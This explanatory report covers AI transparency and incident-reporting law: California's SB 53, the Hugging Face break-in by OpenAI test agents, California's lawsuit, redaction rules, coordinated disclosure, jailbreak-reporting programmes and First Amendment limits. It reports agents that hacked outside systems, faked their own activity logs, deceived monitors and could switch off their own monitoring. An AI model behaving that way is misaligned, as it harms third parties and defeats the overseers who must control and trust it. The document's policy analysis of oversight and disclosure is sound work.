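The Hugging Face attack tested the law's other main requirement, incident reporting. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack had not met the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. According to KQED, the law also excludes evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

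The second reason is open to doubt, because the exclusion covers tests designed to produce deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems to be the kind of behavior the deception category was written for. The state may have thought it couldn't show the required increase in catastrophic risk.

The gap was partly deliberate. Before passing SB 53, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any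 company was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers should have to monitor models in training and testing for signs that they could break into other companies' systems. That would shorten the period in which a developer doesn't know what its agents are doing, but it would help the victim only if the law also required the developer to notify the victim.

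### California goes to court

Prosecutors turned to older laws. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop running such tests until it could control them. They wrote that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September.

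On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled the public by promising safety and security while developing models that disobeyed instructions and deceived their monitors, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published. No court has yet ruled in the case.

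California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance, which means endangering the community at large, and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". If each incident counted as one violation, the penalties would cost OpenAI $200,000, though a court could count many more by treating each misled customer as a separate violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would hurt the company more than those penalties.

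Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. He cites its report in early October that agents used inside the company could switch off their own monitoring, and a research paper it published a month later on how hard it is to supervise capable models. He also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, which may be true despite these disclosures. But a rival that has had similar incidents and published nothing would be much harder to sue, which gives developers a reason not to disclose. The remedy is to require the rival to report as well.

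### Has the law changed anything?

There is a little evidence that SB 53 has changed what developers do. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Developers have also published long launch-day documents more reliably in 2026 than they did in spring 2025. When the Midas Project complained, OpenAI had to defend its conduct against the text of its own framework, knowing it could be fined.

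But SB 53 did not require the year's most revealing disclosures, which were about the break-ins. OpenAI had an obvious reason to come forward in July, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. The public learned about the German website from reporters.

The law may also have encouraged companies to promise less. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. But competition would have encouraged this too. Stelling and colleagues had already found frameworks getting weaker without a clear justification before any state could fine a company for it.

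Separating these causes would be difficult even with good data. The law covers only a handful of large developers, so there are few cases to compare. During its first year, Anthropic also prepared to sell shares, enforcement began in Europe and there was a series of alarming break-ins, all of which gave companies other reasons to publish more. A useful study would measure how long each developer took to tell somebody about a problem after learning of it, for incidents both above and below the reporting threshold. However, companies rarely publish the date on which they learned of a problem.

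Under its own interpretation of the law, California's emergency office does not have to include the Hugging Face attack in its first annual incident summary, due in 2027.

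## What may a developer keep secret, and can disclosure be compelled?

A developer required to disclose a test result can usually withhold part of it. Some common reasons for secrecy are much better than others, and the frontier AI laws accept only some of them. In the United States, a developer can also argue that the Constitution bars the government from forcing it to disclose anything.

### Reasons for secrecy

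The best reason for secrecy is that some details would help attackers. If a developer publishes a full account of how a model broke into a hospital's software, attackers can follow it until somebody fixes the software. This justifies withholding the method, but seldom the finding that the model can do it. Hospitals can prepare if they know that a new model is good at attacking a certain kind of software, and attackers gain much less from that news than from the method. Attackers do still learn that the attack is possible and whose model to steal, so even the finding may have to wait a while, as news of the flaws in Intel's processors did. Once the software is fixed, the developer needs a different reason to withhold either.

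A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. Training methods clearly qualify, and a launch date probably does until launch day. A failure rate is more doubtful, because a rival can't build anything from knowing that an agent exceeds its authority in 5 per cent of tests. The developer may object that rivals would quote the figure to customers, but that is a normal result of giving customers accurate information.

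Trade secrets also have some constitutional protection as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government publishing its safety data. The Supreme Court agreed that the data were property, but held that Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after Congress had authorized publication, because it had accepted that condition in order to sell pesticides. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisins, which it described as a healthy snack rather than a dangerous product. *Monsanto* seems the closer precedent for a frontier model that can attack a power grid, because such a model is also dangerous.

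Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of the 200 questions in a hacking test, but its training data included the answers to 60 of them. It will get those 60 right, plus about 56 of the other 140, and score 58 per cent, which overstates its hacking ability. The error is worse in a test of whether a model behaves well, because a model that has seen the questions may look safer than it is. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep questions private while a test is in use. They can still publish the score, the number of questions and the marking method, show the questions to an outside tester, and release the questions when they retire the test.

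Early results may be too uncertain to be useful, because a few attempts leave a wide range of possible rates, as they did for the bank's agent. A developer can address this by running more attempts before publishing, or by publishing the number of attempts with the result. If customers are already using the model, uncertainty is a poor reason to withhold the results, because even a small chance of serious damage would worry most of them.

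Finally, readers may get more than they can use. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that compulsory disclosures mostly fail because people don't read them or can't apply them. Few subscribers will read a system card of more than 240 pages, but auditors, journalists and rival developers will, and they can pass on the important parts. A developer can also put the two sentences that matter to a bank in the sales documents and leave the rest in the system card. Officials, too, may miss serious reports among trivial ones if companies report every oddity as a precaution.

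### What can a developer redact, and who can check?

California's *SB 53* lets a developer redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly used almost the same words.

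The permitted grounds for redaction don't include embarrassment or uncertainty. A developer that redacted the number in "the model took over the network in 30 of 100 attempts" would struggle to show that the redaction was necessary. But the states require only summaries, so the developer could omit the number instead, without having to explain why, as it would for a redaction.

Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer may leave out of its public summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, and the AI Act requires officials to keep it confidential.

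| Rules | Who can see the original? | How long must the developer keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The redaction clause names nobody | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act | The redaction clause names nobody | 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | The yearly auditor, from 2028 | 5 years; for the audit report, as long as the model is deployed plus 5 years |
| EU code | The AI Office | 10 years after the model goes on the market |

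An early version of the New York bill, *A. 6453*, would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety plan on request. The redaction clause in the final act omits this provision. Before Illinois acted, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The attorneys general of those two states can probably demand the unredacted documents in an investigation, but they would need a reason to open one, and a well-chosen redaction would hide that reason from them.

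The auditor in Illinois can do more, because the audit covers compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the redaction clause. An auditor who finds that the developer blacked out a bad result without good cause should report it. The developer may make the auditor read the documents on its premises and forbid copies or notes. The developer then publishes the audit report with its own "appropriate redactions", and the state agency and attorney general receive that redacted copy, so they may never see the auditor's finding if the developer removes it.

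Employees can also act as a check on what developers redact. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who knows what was redacted can therefore report a suspected violation to California's attorney general, but this law would not protect the engineer for telling a newspaper.

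### Telling different people different things

Much of the conflict over secrecy disappears if the developer doesn't have to tell everyone the same thing. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, worked out such a scheme. (Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two of his co-authors were employees there, so it partly reflects what a developer might accept.) They divide the information by subject:

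| Information | Government | Other developers in the scheme | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods, computing power, current and upcoming training runs | Yes | No | No |
| Test results, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards, monitoring and internal rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer first records safety information in a report and sends it over a secure channel. Other developers receive these reports only if they contribute their own, which gives them a reason to join. Independent experts study the reports and advise officials on what to ask for next. Officials and developers then decide how to respond, for example by running more tests or adding safeguards. Reports to competitors and experts can leave out the developer's name, but reports to officials include it.

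Kolt and colleagues would start with a voluntary scheme in which each company pays a deposit and gets it back gradually if it takes part in good faith. If the duty became compulsory, the law would punish false reports and protect companies from some of the liability that honest reports might create. That protection could stop anyone from using the report itself against the company in court, which would encourage candour. It should not excuse the company for the underlying harm, because that would leave a hospital that suffered the harm worse off than before.

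Anonymity will be hard to maintain with so few frontier developers, because a distinctive test may reveal which company ran it, as the proposal acknowledges. The proposal also doesn't specify when developers should report. The larger gap is that ordinary customers aren't among the recipients. A law firm may sign a one-year contract without hearing about a failed test that a rival developer knows about, or an upcoming training run that a government knows about.

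### A warning before the news gets out

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, concentrated on abilities that are useful for both attack and defence. They interviewed 66 experts and adapted the process that software companies use for security flaws:

1. A finder discovers the ability. This may be the developer's own staff, a hired tester, an independent researcher or a government evaluator.
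2. The finder tells the developer, if it is an outsider, and a coordinator, preferably inside the government. The coordinator sorts the reports and decides which are serious.
3. The coordinator passes the serious ones to defenders, meaning whoever can reduce the harm. They include the agency responsible for that kind of risk, AI companies, and firms such as security companies or makers of synthetic DNA.
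4. The defenders confirm the finding and prepare for it.
5. The public learns last, after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

In their example, a developer finds partway through training that its model is suddenly much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which tells the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council. The developer tightens security around the model, and officials use the model to find and repair weak points in infrastructure. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

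The example is invented, and everything in it goes well. O'Brien and colleagues say that the process works only while attackers either don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. A software company can remove a flaw with a patch, but a new ability will probably spread as other developers catch up. The warning therefore gives defenders extra time, and its value depends on how far behind the attackers are. In software, people who find flaws commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish even if the company has done nothing. A scheme for AI in which "the public learns last" needs a similar deadline, or the public could never be told.

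Parts of the 2024 proposal now exist. California's emergency office and Clayton's task force ask companies for incident reports, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its member companies to share information about threats. But Congress had not created a national coordinator by mid-October 2026. The proposal was also meant to warn people before they were harmed, whereas most of the incident reports that states require come after someone has been hurt.

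### When outsiders find the flaw

Outside researchers regularly find jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that there is often nowhere safe to report them. Both look for such flaws themselves, so they have an interest in better terms for reporting them, but much of their evidence comes from the companies' published rules.

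They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. To report one involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a reward programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's terms stated that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason for secrecy only until the jailbreak is fixed, so the silence after that, which lasts longer, mostly protects the company. These agreements may also stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

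The companies also graded the severity of the reports themselves, usually by criteria that outsiders couldn't see. Other developers excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programmes or had no programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous subjects and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, since a company that acknowledges a report can't later say it didn't know. That fear would discourage companies from reading reports, just as it can discourage them from testing.

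Anthropic has since shown that more openness is possible. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting ways to misuse the model for hacking. Anyone can use the channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic and several partners also published a common scale for rating the severity of such jailbreaks.

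Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to do this for every developer and every kind of danger. It would grade each report, tell all the affected companies and relevant officials at once, allow a limited time for repairs, and then let the researcher publish. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the same centre, but it depends on developers choosing to respond. Customers would probably find the plan's statistics most useful. A bank, for example, could compare how often researchers get past each model's safeguards and how long each developer takes to repair them.

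### Can the government make a company speak?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. A law that compels speech normally faces strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. The state must prove that it has a compelling purpose and that the law is narrowly drawn to achieve it.

Advertising gets less protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as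 health and safety.

The Supreme Court limited this in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that the lenient test didn't apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and abortion was a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to say in their advertisements that they were unlicensed, in up to 13 languages. The Court found this factual disclosure too burdensome for a problem the state hadn't shown to exist. It said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

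*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer comparison for AI. California required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were probably not commercial speech, because the law made companies describe their views on contested subjects in categories the state had chosen. It applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law would probably fail.

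In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court considered a California law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. It again applied strict scrutiny, because the law required businesses to give an opinion about harm. The state pointed out that the reports would be confidential, but the court said the First Amendment was still relevant. A law that requires developers to send risk reports only to officials could therefore still be struck down.

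### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The test case for AI concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its property and is too vague, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI calling the law "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

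On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, reproduces his reasoning on speech. The Ninth Circuit has allowed compelled disclosures that inform customers about a possible purchase, even if the disclosure doesn't propose a sale. Because AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about the data behind a model to help people decide whether to use it or rely on it, the judge thought the law probably regulates commercial speech. He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, but he didn't decide whether the law is valid.

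xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. On 22 July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supported greater transparency, arguing that developers control what the public can learn about their systems. The appeal was still undecided at that point.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a ruling for xAI could endanger other transparency laws. The risk depends on why xAI wins. If the judges decide that AB 2013's required summaries reveal trade secrets, SB 53 should be fairly safe because, unlike AB 2013, it lets developers redact trade secrets. A decision that facts about how a company made its model aren't commercial speech would be much more damaging. It would bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, which belong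 to other circuits. According to Lawfare, the wording of these laws matters more than many policymakers assume.

### A result, a judgement or a forecast

Factual test results look like the safest disclosures to compel. A statement such as "The model took over the test network in 30 of 100 attempts" describes the developer's own product, is either true or false, and helps customers decide whether to buy. A developer might still object that the number is misleading without context, for example because testers had switched the safeguards off. The law can address this by letting the developer add an explanation.

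Requiring developers to state a judgement about risk is harder to defend. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring a cancer warning on the weedkiller glyphosate. One international agency had classed glyphosate as a probable cause of cancer, but many regulators disagreed, so the warning wasn't purely factual and uncontroversial. Experts disagree at least as much about whether a given AI model could cause a catastrophe, so a law that made developers print "this model poses a catastrophic risk" would be at serious risk of being struck down.

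Under SB 53, the developer sets its own thresholds, makes its own assessment and summarises it in its own words, so the state doesn't dictate the conclusion. A challenger would answer that the state still chose the subject, defined "catastrophic risk" and forced the developer to form an opinion, much as California did when it required online businesses to assess risks to children. Both arguments have merit. The law would be safer from challenge if it required results and test methods first, and opinions only where the developer had already formed them for its own purposes.

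It matters whether a forecast describes a plan. "We have scheduled the launch for 14 September" is a fact about the company's present intentions, although the date may change. "Our next model will probably be able to attack a power grid by June" is an opinion about the future. A duty to publish such opinions would be the hardest to defend, and even a duty to publish launch plans would reveal dates that competitors want. A duty to notify officials confidentially, limited to existing plans and tests, would be easier to defend because it burdens the company less, but under *NetChoice* the state would still have to justify it.

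A government can avoid part of the problem by requiring only that developers be honest in what they choose to say. SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements, for example, punishes deception without requiring the developer to disclose anything.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state AI laws, but it had not done so by mid-October 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules. It also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures, which is the objection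 xAI has raised. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress.

The draft Great American AI Act, which would block some state laws for three years, had not passed by mid-October. If a federal law removed the state duties without replacing them, developers could stop publishing their risk summaries and reporting incidents to the states. Fraud and consumer protection claims might survive, depending on the federal law's wording.

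All three states may also avoid a conflict by accepting an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule and then breaks it also breaks the state law. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a federal framework could satisfy Illinois if the administration went beyond this voluntary review and added audits, risk assessments and incident reports.
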